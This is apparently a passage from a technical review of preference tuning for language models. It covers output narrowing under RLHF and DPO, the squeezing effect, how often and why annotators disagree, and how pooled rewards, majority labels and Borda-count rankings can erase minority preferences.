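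The two calculations agree for single-token answers, so the estimate implies strong sharpening only if the same α applies to very short answers, which the researchers did not test separately. The data do support a preference for typical text, but it is still unknown how much of the narrowing in finished models comes from that preference. Measuring this would require tuning matching models on preference data with and without the preference for typical text.

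### How real training differs from the optimum

The optimum is for a model that can give any probability to any response and trains until it can't improve further. But real networks share parameters across all prompts and train for a limited time.

The last stretch of concentration also adds little to the objective. In the 80/20 example with β = 0.1, going from an even split to the optimum raises the objective by 0.62. A model at 99/1 is only 0.008 short of the maximum, so it has about 99% of the available gain. Its entropy is 0.08 bits, thousands of times the entropy at the optimum. A training run that ends there has severely narrowed the model's outputs, but its odds are 99 to 1 rather than the optimal million to one.

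Some tuning runs narrow the model's outputs much less than that. When Xiao and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B with standard RLHF, reducing β from 1 to 0.1 lowered their entropy measure from 1.05 to 0.92. The theory predicts a drop, but this one was modest for a tenfold change in the exponent. GX-Chen and colleagues trained the chat model Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The average reward rose from 10.9 to about 15, while the number of distinct answers per creative prompt went from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and 3.88 with the other. The standard errors were about 0.25, so neither algorithm measurably changed the number of distinct answers. In Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiment, diversity fell as β rose, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

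Training can also concentrate probability on fewer answers than the optimum does. GX-Chen and colleagues asked the language model Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. Since the two numbers earn the same reward, the optimal model keeps the original ratio of their probabilities. But across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model giving the same answer every time, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start.

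Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path that training takes. They analyse a model that adjusts its scores for each outcome by gradient ascent on the average reward. If p_i is the probability of outcome i and a_i is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average, then

d/dt ln(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

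Each outcome's push is proportional to its current probability. The model in the earlier example solves a problem by method A 40% of the time and by method B 20%. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.6 and both methods have an advantage of 0.4. The push is 0.16 for A and 0.08 for B, so A's lead grows even though both methods earn the same reward. According to the equation, the ratio of A to B rises from two to one to about eight to one by the time errors fall to 1%.

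Sinha and colleagues call complete collapse inevitable, but in this example it would take a very long time because the advantages shrink as errors disappear, which slows the drift. Their theorem also applies only to training on reward alone, without a KL penalty. A KL penalty opposes the drift and, with enough training, would return this idealised model to the two-to-one ratio, though if the penalty is weak, a run may end long before that.

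Random sampling also tends to lower entropy. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, study a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, with the same reward for every sample. On average the updates cancel out. Suppose a model that splits its probability 50/50 between two answers is equally likely to move to 60/40 or 40/60. The average is still 50/50, but entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.97 in both cases. From 60/40, an equal chance of moving to 70/30 or back to 50/50 lowers the expected entropy again, to 0.94.

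Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls in this way whenever entropy is a concave function along the possible updates (its graph curves downwards). Expected entropy also falls if every sample earns −1, even though this penalises common answers most often. A single update can still raise entropy, and the concavity condition may not hold at every step in a large network. The theorem concerns training with no real preference in the reward, so it shows how reinforcement learning could reduce variety but not how much of the observed loss has this cause.

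### What DPO does to rejected responses

DPO has the same theoretical optimum as RLHF, but its loss falls when the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The loss can therefore fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability drops proportionally more. In a toy case in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), both probabilities shrank towards zero. Because probabilities must sum to one, the probability these responses lose moves to other responses.

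Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, show that when training lowers the probability of a rejected answer, much of that probability moves to the answer that was already most likely. They call this the *squeezing effect*. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible token, then exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to get probabilities. A training step that pushes one token down lowers its logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's own current probability. The table shows one such step, with a step size of 1, where the rejected answer is "juice".

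| Answer | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 70% | +0.70 | 80% |
| Tea | 20% | +0.20 | 14% |
| Water | 9% | +0.09 | 6% |
| Juice (rejected) | 1% | −0.99 | 0.2% |

Juice could lose only one percentage point, but coffee gains ten, mostly from tea and water, which nobody rejected. The effect is strongest when the rejected answer is already improbable. This is common when people or other models wrote the responses being compared, because the model being tuned may be unlikely to produce either one. The effect should be weaker when the developer samples the responses from the model itself.

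Full DPO also raises the probability of the chosen response, so Ren and Sutherland checked whether squeezing still occurs in practice. They trained small models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families on 5,000 comparisons and tracked the log probabilities of many kinds of response. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected responses and rephrasings of both became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they summed the log probabilities of the model's most likely next token at each position along the chosen response. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

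*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same pattern for Pythia-410M. DPO widened the gap between chosen and rejected responses as intended, but the log probability of both fell, by 11.9 for the chosen responses and 26.4 for the rejected ones. The log probability of the tokens that were already most likely rose by 5.9, whether or not any annotator had preferred them.

These experiments used models with at most 2.8 billion parameters. They measured how peaked the next-token probabilities became along existing responses, not how much newly sampled responses differed in meaning. Those probabilities can become more peaked without narrowing the range of viewpoints a model expresses, so the evidence that squeezing lowers token entropy is stronger than the evidence that it removes viewpoints.

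## How often do annotators disagree, and why?

In most published figures, two people who judge the same pair of responses agree 60% to 80% of the time, where coin flips would give 50%. In two datasets that kept every annotator's verdict, annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% and 24% of comparisons. Differences in length and format seem to explain more of this disagreement than differences in values. It is less clear how much reflects lasting differences between people, because researchers have rarely asked the same person twice.

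### What agreement rates count

Ouyang and colleagues reported that the contractors whose judgments trained InstructGPT's reward model agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Contractors who supplied no training data and hadn't taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening doesn't explain the agreement. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, reported 72% agreement among hired labellers and 73% among researchers. Carelessness among hired workers is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of disagreement.

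*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers about 63% of the time on about 320 comparisons from its helpful-and-harmless data. This figure does not measure how often crowdworkers agreed with one another. The researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was also less accurate on it. Anthropic had largely let the workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, which may also have lowered agreement.

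Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall verdict agreed 62% of the time. Agreement was 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety when crowdworkers judged the two separately. Some of the disagreement over the overall verdict probably came from people weighing helpfulness against safety differently. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports 70% agreement on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness among student annotators, who had first read a list of key features for each request.

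Some of these rates leave out ties. *Learning to summarize* excluded comparisons where either person was indifferent, and Anthropic dropped those where the worker chose the weakest preference. Annotators often declare a tie when they can. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), ties make up 26% of the verdicts in MultiPref, one of the two datasets with individual verdicts.

An average agreement rate also doesn't show how opinion splits on any one comparison. If a share p of annotators prefers response A, two annotators chosen at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², the collision probability of their verdicts. An overall rate of 73% could arise because annotators split 84/16 on every comparison, or because they are unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest. The difference matters for preference tuning, which can turn an 84/16 split into near certainty but doesn't amplify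 an even one.

Telling such cases apart requires many judgments of the same responses, which few datasets have. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception, a dataset from Meta called Community Alignment. For more than 2,500 of its prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses.

### Diverging preferences in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

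*Diverging Preferences* analyses individual annotators' judgments in two datasets whose requests come mainly from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators judged each pair, choosing a response or a tie and marking each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five crowdworkers scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between an annotator's scores for the two responses as a slight preference and a larger difference as significant. They also restored the high-disagreement pairs that HelpSteer2's public version leaves out.

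A pair with opposing preferences counted as diverging only if at least one of those preferences was significant.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

Weighted kappa compares the disagreement between annotators with the disagreement that chance would produce if each annotator gave the same mix of verdicts but at random:

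κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The version used here weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two verdicts on the scale, so a four-step disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-step disagreement. By this measure, disagreement was 73% of the level expected by chance in MultiPref and 61% in HelpSteer2.

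The share of diverging pairs depends partly on how many people judge each pair. If opinion split 84/16 on every pair, two annotators would disagree on 27% of pairs, but four annotators would fail to agree unanimously on 50%. MultiPref's 39% therefore doesn't show that its annotators disagreed more than InstructGPT's contractors, who disagreed 27% of the time. Annotators for the two datasets in the table also answered different questions, and HelpSteer2 has fewer diverging pairs than MultiPref but more pairs with strong preferences on both sides.

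### Ten causes of disagreement

The researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into four classes. A pair can fall into several classes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
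| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

Annotators disagreed over two responses to an underspecified request for the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. One response described what such a server is like, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Annotators also disagreed because of verbosity when comparing two answers about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. A disagreement about safety involved a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, where one response rejected the idea and the other listed methods.

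MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why refusals caused so many more disagreements there than in HelpSteer2.

*Diverging Preferences* concludes that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. The evidence is suggestive but limited. The researchers built their list of causes from 100 diverging pairs per dataset. Three of them then labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset to check whether they would assign the same causes, and their agreement was moderate, with a kappa just under 0.6. With only 100 examples, a frequency of 20% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

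The researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses, without asking the annotators. A large difference in length is a plausible reason to disagree about the necklace answers, but it doesn't show that any annotator has a lasting preference for long or short ones. Even if these preferences are lasting, most concern presentation. A minority that wants shorter answers loses something when a developer ignores it, but its views on contested questions may be the same as the majority's.

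### Disagreement over values

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) present PRISM, a dataset designed to capture disagreement about values. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The researchers asked for some conversations on any topic, some on the participant's values and some on a subject that divides the participant's community. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider, recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

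In a survey before the conversations, participants largely agreed that models should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. Their ratings of how important it was for a model to reflect their own values averaged 54 and varied much more.

Participants' backgrounds somewhat influenced what they discussed. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, older people raised elections more often than younger people, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. Still, most clusters of similar prompts came from people of mixed backgrounds. Ratings also differed among participants who had asked the same question. One such question, "Does God exist?", formed a cluster that included prompts from seven religious and seven non-religious participants.

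Preferences between models varied by region. LLaMA 7B ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Rankings also changed a good deal between random samples of 100 participants, so some of these regional differences may be due to chance. In the US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the models shown.

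PRISM doesn't provide a simple agreement rate, because participants wrote their own prompts and rarely rated the same responses. All were English-speaking crowdworkers, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues ran a more controlled survey of 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday requests and chose between answers that the researchers had selected to express different values. In one of the paper's examples, a reply to someone struggling with a loss could offer religious or secular comfort. In every country, preferences centred on a balanced position but many people leaned towards each end, so nationality is a poor guide to what any one person prefers.

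The researchers also had 21 models answer the same requests. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four responses from a model contained none that expressed traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first. Annotators can't disagree about options they never see, so if the models that supply the responses have narrow outputs, ordinary preference data will overstate how much people agree.

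### Noise or legitimate variation

Developers have often treated disagreement as noise, assuming that one response really is better, that annotators sometimes fail to notice, and that a majority vote corrects their mistakes. In *Learning to summarize*, using the majority verdict of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But a vote brings the labels closer to the prevailing opinion whether the dissenters made mistakes or really preferred the other response, so this result doesn't show whether their disagreement was noise.

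*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data are noise. It counts labels that a statistical method flagged, and a flag alone can't show whether an annotator made a mistake or had an uncommon opinion. The paper notes that ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement.

Other researchers had challenged the view that disagreement is noise before preference tuning became common. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, described seven "myths" about human annotation, most of which they traced to the belief that each item has one correct label. They proposed collecting labels from many people and using the variation to learn about the range of reasonable interpretations. They also claimed that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, which is a much stronger claim than their proposal requires,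 since a sentence can be ambiguous even if truth doesn't always depend on consensus.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, distinguishes *human label variation*, meaning differences between plausible labels, from errors, which have causes such as lapses of attention. Plank acknowledges that separating the two is still a challenge. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. Some methods try to resolve the variation by taking a majority vote or discarding disputed items, and others train on all the labels. Most of this literature concerns classification, such as whether a comment is toxic. In a review of annotation research, Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) argue that the field still tends to treat disagreement as a technical fault.

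### Repeated judgements

Asking the same person a question twice can help show whether annotators disagree because their preferences differ or because each person's answers vary. For example, in one group, 80 people might always choose coffee and 20 always choose tea, while in another, all 100 people choose coffee four times in five. Two people chosen at random would agree about 68% of the time in either group. But a person asked twice would always give the same answer in the first group, and would do so only 68% of the time in the second.

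*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of how consistently people repeat their own judgments. Ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called a response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

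This suggests that much apparent disagreement between people could be inconsistency within each person. The evidence is weak, though, because the margin of error is at least 11 percentage points and a change from a preference to a tie counted as inconsistent. The task was also unusual, because the model had access to the participant's personal information for only one response in each pair.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 cases in the existing PRISM dataset where someone had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these cases (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

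They argue that some verdicts are *non-attitudes*, answers from people who have no real opinion on the question. These are neither legitimate variation nor errors about a preference the person holds. The greeting is a convincing example, but PRISM's participants rated several responses side by side, so a score may also depend on the other responses shown. A 15-point change on a slider also need not change which of two responses a person would choose.

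Inconsistent annotators can shift the overall result instead of averaging out. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings for prompts, the more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a developer couldn't use those traits to select consistent annotators.

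### Group membership and stable differences

Another test is whether verdicts vary with annotators' characteristics. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes DICES, a dataset of safety ratings in which demographic factors predicted disagreement. In the paper's own study, experts judged responses about mental health, and their disagreements matched differences in their professional frameworks. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the variation caused by difficult items from annotators' stable tendencies. In its case study, difficult items alone did not account for most of the disagreement. Annotators also had consistent tendencies, and certain pairs regularly agreed or disagreed.

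Such group patterns show that disagreement isn't purely random. Disagreement could be systematic even without them, since a person's preference for short answers may be stable but unrelated to age or religion.

Stable disagreement can also result from an unclear question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each would give the same verdict if asked again, but clearer instructions might remove the disagreement. The separate questions in *Safe RLHF* may have had this effect.

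Ghafouri and colleagues note that in widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely judges a response twice. So for most of the disagreement in those datasets, nobody can yet say how much comes from individual annotators being inconsistent and how much from lasting differences between annotators.

### When both responses are acceptable

Annotators can choose different responses without objecting to each other's choices. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee et al., 2026) gives the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another is 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Annotators who accept both dates would still be recorded as disagreeing if they had to choose one and picked different dates.

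In one study, 20 Malaysians judged responses to 107 prompts about locally contested subjects such as religion, language and labour. Three people judged each prompt's three responses, and each person could accept any number of them. They accepted more than one response in 70% of judgements. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three people. Choosing a single winner for each of those prompts would discard at least one response that a majority accepted.

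The 79% figure shows that participants were willing to accept most responses, but not that they agreed on which alternatives were valid. They accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted each one at random with that probability, at least two responses would still have won majority support on about 80% of prompts.

Annotators' written reasons are better evidence of why they disagree. On a prompt about speaking Malay in a private company, all three annotators accepted a response with practical advice about corporate life. Two also accepted a response about language and national identity, because it explained the tension between that identity and the way private companies communicate.

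A person may find two responses acceptable and still clearly prefer one. A forced comparison records that preference but not that both responses were acceptable.

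## What does a single reward do with disagreement?

A single reward reduces a split among annotators to one number, the gap between the rewards of two responses. The minority's view can disappear when a developer merges several verdicts into one label, or later when tuning magnifies whatever gap remains. Keeping every verdict prevents only the first loss. In one test, reward models trained on every verdict still didn't distinguish pairs that annotators disputed from pairs they agreed on. A single reward is easier to defend when annotators' differences are small or random.

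### A three-to-two split

Suppose five annotators compare a coffee answer with a tea answer, and three of them choose coffee. A majority label would be the same as if all five had chosen coffee, and training would keep widening the reward gap between the answers. If the developer keeps all five verdicts, the loss is smallest at a gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The reward model then correctly predicts that 60% of annotators will choose coffee.

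At its optimum, the tuning step then raises the annotators' odds to the power 1/β. If the reference model gives both drinks equal probability and β is 0.05, the odds become 1.5^20, or about 3,300 to 1. Tea appears in 0.03% of answers, although 40% of annotators prefer it and the reward model represents their split exactly.

The table compares this with training on the majority label, assuming that the gap stops growing at 2.

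| Labels | Reward gap | Coffee's share at β = 1 | Coffee's share at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.41 | 60% | 99.97% |
| Majority only | 2 | 88% | over 99.9999% |

Users would notice the effect of keeping all five labels at β = 1, but hardly any would at β = 0.05, where tea is very rare either way. A developer who wants the model to keep giving the minority's answer has to change the optimisation as well as the labels.

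Majority labels also exaggerate the more popular answer's lead across a dataset. Suppose a reward model learns from many similar prompts, each judged by a different group of five people from a population that prefers coffee 60/40. Coffee wins about 68% of the majority labels, which raises the fitted reward gap from 0.41 to 0.77. At β = 0.05, the odds in favor of coffee rise from 3,300 to 1 to about 4.5 million to 1.

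Choosing one winner can also hide how widely people accept the losers. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, each prompt had three judges and three responses, A, B and C. When the researchers kept only the most accepted response, A won on 57 of the 107 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14. But at least two judges accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. C won only a quarter as often as A, even though a majority accepted it almost as often. Some of A's lead may come from how the study broke ties, which are common with only three judges. The researchers didn't train a reward model, so their result concerns only the labels.

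### Reward models on disputed pairs

A reward model could limit the damage by giving disputed pairs a smaller reward gap than agreed ones. *Diverging Preferences* tested whether reward models do this. It trained models based on Llama 3 8B Instruct on either MultiPref or HelpSteer2, the two datasets with individual verdicts, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. Some were Bradley–Terry models. Others, trained only on HelpSteer2, used regression to predict the 1-to-5 score annotators gave each response. The paper trained one version of each kind on merged labels and another on all the individual labels.

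They also tested two public reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and Nemotron (70 billion), but only on MultiPref, because both had been trained on parts of HelpSteer2.

The table shows how strongly each model favoured the response it scored higher. For the Bradley–Terry models and Skywork, the figure is the predicted probability that this response would win, so 0.5 means no preference. For the regression models and Nemotron, it is the difference between the two responses' rewards. "Agreed preference" means that no annotator went against the majority's choice, and "agreed tie" means that most annotators called the pair a tie.

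| Model | Labels | Test data | Agreed preference | Agreed tie | AUROC for disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Merged | MultiPref | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.458 |
| Bradley–Terry | All | MultiPref | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.438 |
| Skywork | Public model | MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.494 |
| Nemotron | Public model | MultiPref | 7.33 | 3.48 | 0.400 |
| Bradley–Terry | Merged | HelpSteer2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.482 |
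| Bradley–Terry | All | HelpSteer2 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.489 |
| Regression | Merged | HelpSteer2 | 1.57 | 0.86 | 0.488 |
| Regression | All | HelpSteer2 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.481 |

The last column shows whether a small gap is a sign of disagreement. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen disputed pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair from the rest. A perfect detector would score 1 and random guessing would score 0.5, but every model scored below 0.5.

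Most of these scores are too close to 0.5 to show that the models did worse than chance. Only about 11% of MultiPref pairs have strong preferences on both sides, so a test set of 500 would contain about 55 of them, and the margin of error would be about eight percentage points. Only Nemotron's score is clearly further than that from 0.5. It is safer to conclude that the size of the gap carried almost no information about whether people disagreed.

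The regression model trained on merged scores had an average gap of 0.86 on agreed ties, 1.22 on all diverging pairs and 1.57 on agreed preferences, so disagreement did reduce the gap somewhat. But on pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, the gap was 1.34, larger than on diverging pairs in general. A model that tracked disagreement should have had its smallest gap on those pairs.

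Training on every label made the reward models less decisive on agreed pairs as well as disputed ones. On MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry models' average probabilities correspond to reward gaps of about 1.32 with merged labels and 0.71 with all labels. On ties, the gap fell from 0.66 to 0.32. Shrinking every gap acts like raising β, so it preserves a little variety everywhere, not specifically on disputed pairs. At β = 0.05, a gap of 0.71 still produces odds of about 1.4 million to 1, and the gap of 0.32 on ties produces about 640 to 1.

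The change reduced accuracy only slightly. The MultiPref model matched 64.8% of individual verdicts after training on all labels, compared with 66.3% after training on merged ones. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 67.8% and 68.3%.

Even a perfectly fitted reward gives both responses in a pair the same score when people are evenly split between them and when nobody prefers either one, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the scores.

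### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models to compare responses, both to evaluate finished assistants and to produce preference data. *Diverging Preferences* tested a judge prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark that ranks assistants using such comparisons, and recorded how often the judge picked a winner instead of declaring a tie.

| Annotators' verdicts | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
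|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner about as often when people disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often overall when people disagreed, but not when there were strong preferences on both sides. The researchers conclude that such judges promote the majority's preference, but these figures don't show whether the judge picked the majority's side.

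In further tests on disputed pairs where one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both responses refused, it preferred those that encouraged the user to seek professional help over those that didn't 77% of the time. Refusals that plainly stated a complete inability to help won 22% of the time, while those that criticised the user's request or values won 65%.

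The judge also gave higher scores to responses that answered several interpretations of an unclear request than to responses that asked the user what they meant. On a set of underspecified prompts, the averages were 8.48 and 6.94 out of 10. Some users may well prefer a full answer to being asked a question, but an assistant whose developer chose to have it ask would score lower as a result.

To see whether this affects an existing benchmark, the researchers ranked WildBench's prompts, which come from real users, by how much they expected people to disagree about the answers, then read the 50 most divisive. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. Another eight prompts were underspecified. In six of those, one of the assistants asked for clarification, and that assistant lost in five of them.

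A tie isn't always the right verdict when people disagree about two answers. The judge's task is to decide which answer is better, not to predict whether people will disagree, and sometimes the minority has missed an error. The problem for preference tuning is that a judge with consistent preferences produces consistent labels, so training data built from them lacks the disagreement that people would have shown.

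### Pooled preferences and the Borda count

With more than two possible answers, a single reward doesn't necessarily favour the majority's choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when annotators' choices depend on *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a verdict but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. The annotator's identity is one example. They prove that Bradley–Terry training then ranks responses by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting:

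BC(a) = average probability that a random annotator prefers a to another response

The proof uses the fact that, at the minimum of the loss, the fitted rewards predict as many wins for each response as it actually received, apart from a small correction if the developer penalises large rewards. A response with more total wins therefore gets a higher reward. This result requires unlimited data, a reward model that can give any response any score, and equally frequent comparisons of every pair.

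The same five annotators now have a third option, juice. The three who chose coffee rank the drinks coffee, tea, juice, and the other two rank them tea, juice, coffee. Each cell below gives the share of annotators who prefer the row's drink to the column's.

| | Coffee | Tea | Juice | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Tea | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
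| Juice | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

Coffee beats both tea and juice by three votes to two, yet tea gets the highest reward because everyone prefers it to juice. The reward model predicts that 58% of people will choose tea over coffee, although only 40% do. At β = 0.05, with a reference model that gives each drink equally often, the tuned model gives tea about 450 times as often as coffee. Adding juice, which nobody ranks first, therefore makes optimisation nearly eliminate coffee, whereas it nearly eliminated tea when those were the only two drinks.

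Ranking tea first can be wrong by the standard of how much people benefit, even though tea is a compromise that no annotator ranks last. Suppose the three coffee drinkers value coffee at 10, tea at 1 and juice at 0, while the other two value tea at 2, juice at 1 and coffee at 0. The average values are 6 for coffee, 1.4 for tea and 0.4 for juice. Coffee has the highest average value and wins every majority vote, but tea still gets the highest reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist.

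No algorithm can fully solve this problem using comparisons alone. A comparison records which response someone prefers, but not by how much, so two populations with very different average values can produce identical data. For any fixed method of learning from comparisons, there is provably a population whose average values it ranks incorrectly, even with unlimited data.

They give a hypothetical example in which this harms a minority. A company tunes a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Suppose 80% of customers lose one unit of value from reading about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, and 20% gain ten. Including the information adds 1.2 units per person on average, but customers prefer the answer without it in four comparisons out of five, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

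The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the drinks example, the three coffee drinkers could claim to prefer juice to tea. Tea's average win rate would fall to 40% and juice's would rise to 50%, leaving coffee first at 60%. An annotator would need to know a lot about the other annotators and responses to plan this, and the theorem doesn't show that anyone misreports in practice.

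Hidden context can also come from the instructions. For some comparisons in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, workers chose the more helpful response, and for others they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give a harmful answer.

| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
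|---|---|---|
| Helpful part | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless part | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but scored the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreaks. Its input did not show which question the worker was answering, so it had to trade off the two goals. The researchers tested only the reward models, so these figures are not the rates at which a tuned assistant would give harmful answers.

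### Groups with opposed preferences

The Borda result describes which ranking a pooled reward produces. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) ask in *MaxMin-RLHF* how far that reward must be from what each group wants. They divide the population into groups and use total variation distance to measure how much two groups' preferences differ. Training on everyone's comparisons fits an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data.

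Suppose 60% of annotators choose coffee over tea 80% of the time, and the other 40% choose coffee 20% of the time. The pooled rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%. Fitted separately, each group would have a reward gap of 1.39, in favour of coffee for the first group and tea for the second. The pooled gap is 0.24 in favour of coffee, which is too small for the first group and in the wrong direction for the second.

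Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower limit on this mismatch. If φ is the list of weights that the reward model gives to features of a response, and φ_u is the list that would fit group u, then

‖φ − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D

Here η is the group's share of the data, D is an upper limit on the size of the features, and ε measures how distinctive the group is. With two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their preferences, which is 0.6 in the example. The mismatch grows as the group gets smaller or more distinctive.

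The researchers then compare the model tuned on the pooled reward with one tuned only for group u, scoring both by the group's own reward minus the KL penalty. They show that the pooled model's score is lower by at least a constant times ε(1 − η)/(β²D²), and call this an impossibility result. The bound shows that the shortfall can't be zero, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the shortfall's size. The formula grows without limit as β shrinks, while the reward that a group can lose is finite, so the constant can't stay the same at every β.

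The result also doesn't show which group loses most, since its lower limit is positive for every group, including the majority. In the coffee and tea example, pooling makes the reward wrong for both groups, but optimisation makes nearly all of the loss fall on the tea group, which is the minority. At β = 0.05, starting from an even reference, the pooled model gives coffee 99.2% of the time. Measured by each group's own objective, the coffee group loses about 0.009 units compared with a model made for it alone, while the tea group loses about 1.37.

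The proof assumes a fixed number of separate groups, Bradley–Terry choices within each one, and enough data to fit the reward exactly. It also requires group u to be the furthest group from at least one other group. Real annotators may not fall into such separate groups. In the surveys of values by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, for example, people within each country spread across a range, with many in the middle.

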